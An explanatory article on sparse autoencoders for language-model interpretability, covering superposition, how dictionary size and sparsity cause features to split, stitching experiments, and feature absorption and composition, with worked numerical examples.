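# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and whether a model's features depend on the analyst

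## What is a sparse autoencoder feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand, which are usually called features. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into mechanisms humans can read. The features depend partly on how the researcher set up the autoencoder. A small SAE may have a single feature for mathematical prose in general, where a larger one has separate features for abstract algebra and machine learning. This is called feature splitting, and it raises the question of whether a model has a definite set of features, or has one only after somebody chooses how to divide it up.

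### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the main vector passed between layers has 768 numbers per token. These numbers can be treated as coordinates in a 768-dimensional space, which is why researchers talk about directions in a model's activations.

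In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, but most neurons don't stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic.

One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen in a tiny network trained to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles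 and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

When features overlap, activating one makes others with nearby directions seem slightly active too, and the network has to filter out this interference. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so they interfere with each other less. High-dimensional spaces also make overlap easier to manage. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones.

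Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition, going as far as networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example. Suppose a network has one on-off neuron, and four equally common situations each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the network has to guess among three tokens in the others, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two situations, the network always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so the network predicts better with a polysemantic neuron. The researchers therefore left the model as it was and looked for its features after training.

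### Taking a vector apart and putting it back

The SAE rests on the assumption that each activation vector x is roughly a fixed bias plus a weighted sum of directions, with only a few of the weights above zero:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here b is the bias, each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly direction i is present in x. The dictionary size, m, is normally far larger than the number of entries in x. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions.

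The encoder computes the strengths. For each i it has a set of weights wᵢ and a constant cᵢ:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so most of the strengths come out as exactly zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by its direction, adds everything up together with b, and gives the rebuilt vector x̂. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a great many activation vectors (8 billion in the Anthropic experiments):

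loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and the analyst sets its weight λ. The directions must have length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match.

A made-up example with two-number vectors shows the whole cycle. Let x = (4, 5) and b = (1, 1), and let the dictionary hold three directions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder weights are w₁ = (1, −0.75), w₂ = (−1.5, 1) and w₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Every c is −0.2, and λ is 0.1. Subtracting the bias from x leaves (3, 4). Then:

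- f₁ = ReLU(3 − 3 − 0.2) = 0
- f₂ = ReLU(−4.5 + 4 − 0.2) = 0
- f₃ = ReLU(1.8 + 3.2 − 0.2) = 4.8

The decoder returns (1, 1) + 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.88, 4.84), which is close to x = (4, 5). The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.48, so the loss is 0.52. An SAE with only d₁ and d₂ could reconstruct x perfectly with strengths of 3 and 4, but its penalty, and so its loss, would be 0.70. The single slanted direction gives a lower loss, although it is less accurate, because the loss includes a penalty on activity as well as the error.

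The SAE's encoder is deliberately weak. Stronger methods for finding sparse decompositions exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they might find features in the activations that the model itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like a layer of the model, so it should be about as good at separating overlapping directions.

### Latents belong to the autoencoder

Each pair of an encoder row and a decoder direction is called a latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent as a learned feature of the SAE, as opposed to a feature of the data. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "feature" for a property of the model's representations or behaviour that a latent *may* capture. Exactly what makes something a feature is disputed, but latents,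 which the analyst's training run produces, are still distinct from features, which the model is supposed to have.

Much of the literature doesn't distinguish latents from features. Bricken and colleagues call their latents features throughout, and *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines a feature in an SAE as the activation of a single latent neuron. This is harmless when every latent tracks a feature, but some latents may not. Some of the large Anthropic dictionaries contained a cluster of latents that fired on roughly one token in ten million. Almost none of them made sense to a human reader, and the researchers concluded that the cluster was probably an artefact of training the autoencoder. The latents also miss part of the original vector, since the rebuilt vector never quite equals it. Researchers who trace a model's computation through latents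 therefore often add the missing part back in as an error term, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does, so that the model's outputs stay the same.

An SAE is trained only on activations, so its latents could in principle pick up patterns in the text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues checked for this by looking at effects on the model's output, which play no part in the SAE's training. One of their latents fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. When they removed the latent's contribution from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, which is good evidence that the latent's direction matters to the model. The neuron whose activity best matched this latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so nobody inspecting neurons one by one would have found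 the latent. These results don't show whether the model treats Arabic script as one unit, and the same dictionary held several other latents that fired on parts of Arabic text.

### What the analyst decides

Before any latent exists, somebody has to settle six things. The SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small make a convenient illustration.

- The layer. They used the stream of information at layer 8.
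- The training text. They ran the model on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.
- The dictionary size. They trained eight SAEs, doubling from 768 latents to 98,304.
- The sparsity level. They fixed the penalty weight, which gave an L0 (the average number of latents active on a token) of between 35 and 44. Analysts who take ready-made SAEs choose too: *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* draws on a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 model and takes, at each layer, the SAE whose L0 is closest to 100.
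- The type of autoencoder. The version above uses ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the strengths. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents on each token. BatchTopK spreads the same budget over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it passes a threshold learned for that latent.
- The random seed, which sets the starting weights.

Of these decisions, the layer and the text are part of the question. Someone who asks what GPT-2 represents at layer 8 on web pages has no reason to expect the same answer for layer 3 on computer code, and a difference between the two answers is a finding about the model. The seed is arbitrary, so any result that changes with it reflects the method or how loosely the data determine the answer. The type of autoencoder is also mostly arbitrary, because the types are competing ways of estimating the same thing, though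 each makes its own assumption about how sparsity works.

Dictionary size and sparsity level are hard to classify, and much of the disagreement over feature splitting is about whether they are part of the question being asked or part of the method for answering it. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that an unlimited dictionary would return, and that a smaller dictionary gives a coarser summary of it. On this view, size depends on the resources available and sets the level of detail, like the resolution of a photograph. Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs find a canonical list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible units. They call the choice of size subjective and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. If they are right, size is part of the question, and a claim about "the model's features"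 is incomplete unless it specifies the dictionary size.

### When two latents count as the same

Researchers use two main rules to decide whether a latent reappears in a dictionary trained with a different size or seed.

The rule that takes less computation compares decoder directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. It needs only the two decoders and no text. Leask and colleagues treat a latent in a larger SAE as having a counterpart in a smaller one when the cosine similarity reaches 0.7, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) applies the same threshold to SAEs that differ only in their seed. This threshold is a convention, and for the Gemma 2 SAEs, Leask and colleagues found that 0.4 separated old information from new better than 0.7 did.

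The other rule matches latents by the correlation between their activations when both SAEs are run on the same text. It is the natural choice for SAEs trained on different models, whose activation spaces have no directions in common. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers with different random seeds, fitted an SAE to each, and paired each latent with the most correlated latent in the other SAE, using about 41 million tokens. The Arabic latent's match had a correlation of 0.91. The median over all latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way.

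Suvorikova and colleagues prove that cosine similarity can be 1 while activation similarity is 0, and the reverse. Two latents can share a direction while one fires only on the names of weekdays and the other only on months, or they can fire on exactly the same tokens while pointing at right angles to each other. In trained SAEs, the two measures agree better than this worst case suggests. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that the measures were closely related (R² = 0.87) among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares several kinds of dictionary on an image model and ranks their consistency in the same order whether it matches latents by direction or by activation.

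Activation similarity also depends on the text. Suvorikova and colleagues measured the distance between the dictionaries of five SAEs trained on one tiny story-writing model, using stories about animals and then stories about families. For the same SAEs, the distance was 2.6% greater on the family stories. This effect was small and did not appear consistently in larger models.

The pairing procedure can matter as much as the similarity measure. A researcher may match each latent to its nearest neighbour, which allows two latents to have the same partner, or require one-to-one pairs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses an even stricter test, counting a latent as shared only if one-to-one matching of the encoders and of the decoders gives the same partner, with both similarities above 0.7. Percentages of "shared features" from different papers are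 therefore often not comparable. None of these tests measures a latent's effect on the model's output, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes reporting, alongside the cosine, how many matched pairs also have matching effects on the output.

### Composed of features, or described by them

Bricken and colleagues asked what it would mean if a good sparse decomposition of a model's activations existed. Models might be fundamentally composed of features, or features might be a convenient description that an observer makes afterwards. They remained agnostic, but counted the matches between their two transformers as some evidence that features exist beyond the individual model. This evidence is modest, as they acknowledged, since the two transformers had the same architecture and were trained on the same text. Latents that recur in both could reflect regularities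 in the text or artifacts of the SAE method, as well as anything the models are made of. The paper also allowed that a model's features might form continuous families instead of a list of separate items, in which case there may be no correct number of features.

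## What happens to features when the dictionary grows?

Dictionary size is the easiest of the analyst's decisions to study on its own. A researcher can keep the model, the layer and the text the same, train one SAE with a thousand latents and another with ten thousand, and look for the latents of each in the other. Four things can happen:

- A latent persists if the larger dictionary has one with nearly the same direction that fires on nearly the same text.
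- A latent splits if several narrower latents in the larger dictionary cover its territory between them.
- Latents merge if a single latent in the larger dictionary combines several from the smaller one.
- A latent appears for the first time if nothing in the smaller dictionary resembles it.

If a model had a fixed list of features, larger dictionaries should keep the latents from smaller ones and add new ones. Some latents do persist and new ones do appear, but splitting and merging fit this expectation less well because they replace latents that somebody may already have interpreted.

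### Base64 and the word "the"

Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting in 2023. They trained dictionaries on a one-layer transformer and closely compared three of them, which had 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents.

Their main example is base64, a way of writing any data, such as an email attachment, as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for it, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three, which together fired on roughly the same tokens, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more.

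Two of the three were easy to tell apart, since one preferred letters and the other digits. Both raised the probability of much the same next tokens, but the digit latent raised the probability of further digits far less. The researchers attributed this to the tokenizer, which would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token is normally followed by something else.

It was not obvious what the third latent responded to. One token that activated it strongly was ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces in a row. This clue led the researchers to decode the strings that activated each latent most. The third latent's strings contained stretches of ordinary text in ASCII, the standard code for English characters, and those of the other two did not. The researchers had not been looking for this distinction. An SAE can separate the two kinds of string only if the model's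 activations differ between them, and the smaller dictionary had not shown that difference.

The other example concerns mathematical prose. The 512-latent dictionary had three latents for technical writing, one of which fired most strongly on the word "the". At 16,384 latents, more specialised versions replaced that latent and made different next words more likely.

| Dictionary size | Where the latent fires | Next words it favours |
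|---|---|---|
| 512 | mathematical prose in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| 16,384 | machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| 16,384 | abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| 16,384 | gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

The larger dictionaries also had separate latents for "the" and "a", which tend to come before slightly different noun phrases. The predictions in the right-hand column are the best reason to take these splits seriously because, as with the Arabic latent, effects on the output are an independent check. If the narrower latents were arbitrary subdivisions of the broad one, we would not expect their predictions to suit their subjects so well.

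To trace which latents came from which, Bricken and colleagues compared activations between dictionaries. For each pair of latents, they computed the cosine similarity of the activations twice, once on the tokens where the first latent fired and once on the tokens where the second fired, and kept the higher value. They linked the pair if that value exceeded about 0.4. Using the higher value allows a narrow latent to be linked to a broad one if the two have similar activations wherever the narrow one fires, even if the broad one also fires on many other tokens.

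Latents at one dictionary size both split and merged to produce the latents at the next, so the links did not form a tree in which each broad latent divides into its own separate branches. How tangled the graph looks depends partly on the 0.4 cut-off, which the researchers chose to keep it readable. But a tree would have been surprising anyway, because a latent for "the" in machine learning papers could just as well descend from a general latent for "the" as from a general latent for machine learning.

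Similarity scores can also miss splits. The small dictionary had many latents that each fired on every instance of one token, such as the "P" at the start of words like "Pattern". These looked like errors, because the model could learn what usually follows a token without using this layer. In the larger dictionaries, the researchers found a collection of "P" latents, each with its own contexts and its own effect on the next word. They found these by reading through the latents rather than by measuring similarity.

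### Concepts too rare for a small dictionary

The Anthropic team then moved to a much larger commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on its middle layer, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On a typical token, fewer than 300 latents were active in each. The researchers called a latent dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents.

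One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary also split, becoming two in the middle dictionary and 11 in the largest. In the same part of the dictionary, the two larger SAEs had a new group of latents for earthquakes. The smallest SAE had nothing like them, even among its nearest latents.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also tests which concepts have their own latent. The researchers gave the model a phrase naming a concept, took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any explanation was specific to that concept. They did this for between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

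Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. Elements that appeared often almost always had one, while those that appeared rarely or never usually did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the cut-off was similar in all four categories. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. Rescaling the results by the number of working latents made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion working latents.

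Even in the SAE with 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of them and many streets in some of them. The SAE may still represent the other boroughs through combinations of latents. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York state would together be enough to specify New York City.

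The test would have missed any dedicated latent that was active but not among the top five, and its frequencies come from a word search, so the count for the element lead includes the verb. It also can't distinguish splitting from first appearance. A new latent for a rare metal may have split from a general chemistry latent, or it may have no predecessor, as seems to be the case for the earthquake latents.

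The features an SAE finds may also depend on the text the analyst trains it on. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained on text that closely resembled the model's own training text, so the researchers could not tell whether a concept was more likely to get a feature because it was common in the model's text or in the SAE's. If the model's text matters, the dictionaries are finding the concepts the model learned best. If the SAE's text matters, an analyst who trained the same SAE on medical journals would get features for more diseases from the same model.

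### Stitching two autoencoders together

The Anthropic studies gave examples of features splitting and of new features appearing as the dictionary grows, but they did not measure how much of a larger dictionary each accounts for. To measure this, Leask and colleagues designed a method called SAE stitching and applied it to GPT-2 Small. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved.

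1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find its highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. Below 0.7, call it a novel latent. Otherwise call it a reconstruction latent.
2. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE, one at a time. Each keeps its own encoder and decoder direction, so the output becomes the sum of the old contributions and the new ones, with a weighted average of the two SAEs' biases.
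3. Link every latent in the smaller SAE to every latent in the larger one that reaches the threshold. The links divide the latents into connected groups, which may contain one latent from each side, one from the smaller and several from the larger, or several from both.
4. Swap the groups. Remove a group's members from the smaller SAE and put in its members from the larger one.

Novel latents can simply be added to the smaller SAE, but reconstruction latents are swapped in because the smaller SAE already has their information. If one of its latents contributes 5 units along some direction and a near-copy adds another 5, the result is far too large. Leask and colleagues confirmed this by individually adding the latents of a 1,536-latent SAE to a 768-latent SAE. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error, and those above it tended to increase it.

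Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 657 were novel. The other 879 were reconstruction latents, only 111 more than the smaller SAE's total of 768, so splitting accounted for few of the added latents unless many of the smaller SAE's latents had disappeared. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller SAE's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement. Some of the novelty is noise, since only 94% of latents had a counterpart even between SAEs of equal size.

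One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's average squared error is 2.70 on tokens where this latent is inactive and 3.29 where it is active. The larger SAE's error also rises on those tokens, from 2.23 to 2.52, but only about half as much. The smaller SAE had therefore missed something, rather than representing "make sure" more coarsely. The pattern was similar across all 657 novel latents.

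Leask and colleagues report that swapping, by contrast, lowered L0 on average, because the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents. They also report that swapping improved the reconstruction on average, but their appendix shows that the typical swap raised the error, so the average gain probably comes from a minority of swaps. Most splits seem to mainly improve sparsity and add little new information. The researchers alternated additions and swaps to move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288, doubling the dictionary at each stage. They did the same between two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

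Over the full range of GPT-2 dictionaries, the error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

| Dictionary size | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Part of the early improvement comes from the rise in L0 from 35 to 44 over the first three doublings, since an SAE that uses more latents per token can reconstruct more accurately. From 6,144 latents on, L0 barely changes, so the fall in error from 1.63 to 1.14 is a cleaner measure of what a larger dictionary adds. Each doubling reduces the error by less than the one before, but the error was still falling at 98,304 latents.

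In some of the connected groups, one latent in the larger SAE was similar to several in the smaller one, which does not fit the idea of splitting. Leask and colleagues interpreted these latents as compositions, each representing a combination of things the smaller SAE represented separately.

The 0.7 threshold also affects what counts as a split. Suppose a broad latent points in the average direction of n narrower latents, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of r. Each narrower latent then has a similarity to the broad one of √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n). If r is 0.4 and the broad latent splits in two, each part has a similarity of 0.84, which is above the threshold. If it splits into 11 parts with the same r, each has a similarity of 0.67, and the method counts all 11 as novel. Real latents are not this regular, but the calculation suggests that the threshold is least reliable at separating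 split latents from novel ones when a latent has split into many parts. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold by calculating what fraction of each latent's activity goes to each of its counterparts, so a latent can be mostly preserved and partly split.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) estimates how many latents persist as the dictionary grows. It compares the latents of each dictionary with those of every larger one, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7, and counts a latent as persistent if it has a match in all of them. On a model labelled Gemini, 59.2% of the latents persisted from a dictionary of 512, 72.6% from one of 4,096 and 48.5% from one of 32,768.

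The same paper includes a control for sparsity. The original SAEs allowed 32 or 64 active latents per token. When the researchers replaced them with SAEs of the same sizes that allowed 128, persistence fell to 43.2%, 58.7% and 39.3%. In a direct comparison at 32,768 latents, only 50.3% of the original SAE's latents had a match in its same-sized replacement. Changing the sparsity altered the set of latents about as much as moving to larger dictionaries did, so researchers can't attribute all the turnover to size when both vary.

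Some newer SAEs have a progression from broad to narrow latents built into their training. One example is Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for Google's Gemma 3 models. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which uses the collection's dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, explains that each training run covers several nested dictionary sizes. The smaller sizes tend to hold broad latents that activate on many texts, and the larger ones hold more specific concepts. The training method therefore encourages any neat hierarchy that an analyst finds in these dictionaries.

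Larger dictionaries generally have latents that are easier to interpret. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that scores the interpretability of SAE latents, compared 15 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and the wider ones scored consistently higher. This doesn't show that they match the model's concepts better. Leask and colleagues also tested how well the single best latent in each of their GPT-2 dictionaries could identify a known property, such as whether an Amazon review was positive. Accuracy rose with dictionary size for only some properties. A latent that responds to a narrow set of inputs can be easy to interpret and still be a poor detector of the general property.

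*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. It tests this on a network of 64 hidden neurons trained on three tasks. Each task was to tell whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. Because the tasks are known, so is the rough limit on how many features could matter. With a moderate sparsity penalty, the number of features in use levelled off as the dictionary grew to 16 times the number of neurons. With a penalty ten times weaker, it kept growing at every size tested, which the paper attributes to splitting. For a language model, nobody knows the limit in advance, so it is much harder to tell whether a growing count comes from undiscovered features or from too weak a penalty.

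Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested whether the number of latents in use levels off as the dictionary grows. They trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input, on a small language model with 67 million parameters. When they increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number that fired at least once per million tokens rose almost in proportion. The directions of the new latents indicated that they were mostly splits of old ones. The researchers' own method, which divides up the model's parameters instead of its activations, used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts whether they allowed it half or four times as many parts as in their main run.

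The transcoder result is hard to reconcile with the Claude 3 Sonnet study. That study's frequency rule implies that a dictionary of 32,000 latents should only just be reaching concepts that appear once in 32,000 tokens, and that most of its growth should still come from new concepts. The rule may not carry over from SAEs on a much larger model to transcoders on a small one, since the small model may have fewer features to find. Or the transcoders may have started splitting common concepts long before they ran out of rarer ones.

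## Why does training for sparsity split features?

An SAE is trained only to lower the sum of its reconstruction error and a penalty on the strengths of its active latents. Neither term rewards having one latent per concept, so an SAE may split common concepts before it has covered the rare ones, even though this seems to waste latents. A small worked example shows how this objective alone can replace one general latent with several specific ones.

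### One general property and three specific ones

Suppose a model represents a general property p, such as mathematical prose, and three specific ones, c₁, c₂ and c₃, such as algebra, geometry and statistics. Their four directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Whenever p is present, exactly one of the specific properties is too, each equally often, and they never occur without p. The activation vector on mathematical text is therefore p + c₁, p + c₂ or p + c₃, with a squared length of 2. On other text it is zero, so the example needs no bias. Assume λ is small enough that we can ignore how much the penalty reduces the feature strengths.

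An SAE with one latent has to use a single direction for all three vectors. The best choice is the direction of their average, p + (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/3. Each vector has a squared length of 2, and its component along this direction has a squared length of 4/3. That leaves 2/3, or a third of the total, unexplained.

An SAE with three latents can give each vector its own unit-length direction, (p + cᵢ)/√2. If the encoder weights for latent i are √2 times cᵢ, that latent has a strength of √2 when cᵢ is present and zero otherwise. The reconstruction is exact, one latent is active, and the strengths sum to about 1.41.

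An SAE with four latents could have one each for p, c₁, c₂ and c₃, matching how we set the model up. It would also reconstruct every input exactly, but two latents would be active each time, with strengths adding up to 2. Both codes reach the same point, but this one follows two sides of a square while the other takes the shorter diagonal.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active per input | Sum of strengths | Squared length unexplained |
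|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad latent | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | one third |
| One latent for two of the vectors, one for the third | 2 | 1 | 1.29 on average | one sixth on average |
| A latent for each p + c | 3 | 1 | 1.41 | none |
| Separate latents for p and each c | 4 | 2 | 2 | none |

Training therefore favours the three narrow latents, and the broad latent disappears even if there is room for a fourth. Bricken and colleagues saw this pattern with base64. Each narrow latent has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the broad one, so it would count as a reconstruction latent, not a novel one, under the 0.7 threshold that Leask and colleagues used.

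We gave the model in this example a direction for p, but none of the dictionaries that training favours has a latent for p alone. Even the single broad latent includes a third of each specific property. With the three narrow latents, p shows up only in the angles between them. Each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5 because all three include p.

### Absorption

In real text, a general property often occurs without any of the specific properties that have their own latents. Suppose that a general property p occurs alone on 10% of inputs, p occurs with a specific property c on 5%, and neither occurs on the rest. Separate latents for p and c would average 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.20 active latents per input.

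The SAE now needs a latent for p to cover the 10%. On the other 5%, it can still reduce activity by keeping the p latent inactive and using a second latent, with the direction (p + c)/√2, to reconstruct both properties at once. The average number of active latents falls to 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, and the average sum of strengths falls from 0.20 to 0.17.

For this to work, the p latent has to fire on p but not on p + c. An encoder direction of p − c is enough:

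- On p alone, (p − c) · p = 1 − 0 = 1.
- On p and c together, (p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. The latent for p looks like a detector of p, and its decoder direction is exactly p, but it is inactive on a third of the inputs where p is present. Comparing decoder directions can't reveal this. If a smaller SAE had a latent that activated whenever p was present, and a larger SAE had the latent described here, the cosine similarity of their decoder directions would be 1, and a count of persistent latents would include the latent for p.

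Chanin and colleagues also proved that, in a simple case, more absorption always lowers the loss. They vary the degree of absorption, δ, from 0 to 1. The general latent has the encoder direction p − δc, and the specific latent has the decoder direction c + δp. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, while the sum of strengths on p + c is 2 − δ, so training pushes δ towards 1. The proof doesn't require decoder directions to have length 1. With that requirement, the sum becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still decreases as δ rises, from 2 to 1.41.

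In experiments on artificial data with four known features, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared, as the proof predicts. Absorption was weaker when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time: the general latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Absorption appeared even in a BatchTopK SAE, because leaving one latent inactive frees a place in its budget of active latents for reconstructing something else.

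### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word, a general property with a known correct answer. The hierarchy is strict, since every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word starting with S. Most of their experiments used Gemma 2 2B and its public SAEs, Gemma Scope, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

1. They prompted the model with example words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give. It was good at this.
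2. They recorded the activations at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds the direction that best separates positive from negative cases. They tested the probes on the 20% of words they had held back.
3. For each letter, they found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.
4. Where the probe identified the letter but the latent was silent, they set other latents to zero one at a time, or approximated the effect of doing so. They measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the wrong letters.

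No SAE's letter latents matched the probes. In the sparser SAEs, these latents seldom fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In the denser SAEs, they missed few of the right words but fired on many wrong ones.

One latent at layer 3 fires on words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). It doesn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The direction of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's score for S far more than setting any other latent to zero. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction before zeroing it, which is strong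 evidence that the model was getting the first letter of "short" through this latent.

To measure how common absorption is, they counted a case only if none of the main latents for the letter fired and a single other latent clearly had the largest effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on two other small models. Wider and sparser SAEs absorbed more. The count probably understates absorption, since it leaves out cases where the main latents fire weakly or several latents absorb the letter together. They chose the cut-offs by inspecting examples, though they report that nearby values work about as well. They tested only up to layer 17, because after that the model has already moved the information about the letter to the position where it gives its answer.

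Some splits in the same SAEs were harmless. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, and an analyst who finds both can add them together. Absorption is worse for an analyst because the exceptions are hard to predict. Chanin and colleagues point out that these exceptions matter most when detecting something like bias or deceptive behaviour, where a latent that misses a few cases could give false reassurance. First letters are an unusually strict hierarchy, though, so we can't infer from these experiments how much absorption affects looser hierarchies.

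### Colours and shapes

Features can split even without a hierarchy. For example, inputs might each have one of three colours and one of three shapes, in every combination, with the six colour and shape directions all at right angles. An SAE with a latent for each colour and each shape needs six latents, and two are active on every input, with strengths that add up to 2. An SAE with a latent for each combination needs nine, but only one is active on each input, with a strength of 1.41. The nine-latent SAE has the lower loss, although it has no latent for red or for triangles.

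Demian Till gave an early account of feature composition in 2024, arguing that an SAE with enough latents should represent combinations of features instead of the features themselves. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) illustrates Till's point with an SAE that learns a latent for red triangles in addition to those for red and for triangles.

Composition and splitting can be two descriptions of the same change. An analyst who follows the "red" latent into the larger dictionary sees it split into red squares, red circles and red triangles, while one who follows the "triangle" latent sees a different split. The "red triangle" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both the "red" and "triangle" latents. This may explain why Leask and colleagues found single latents in a larger SAE that resembled several in a smaller one.

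The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes need 30 separate latents but 1,000 combined ones. An SAE may still learn some combinations before it has learned every individual feature, if those combinations are common enough. Suppose an SAE has latents for two common features and one latent to spare, and that λ is 0.1. Using the spare latent for a feature the SAE has missed lowers the loss by about 0.90 each time that feature occurs. Using it for the combination of the two common features lowers the loss by only about 0.056 each time they occur together. The combination is therefore the better use of the latent if it occurs more than about 16 times as often as the missing feature, or about 170 times as often if λ is 0.01.

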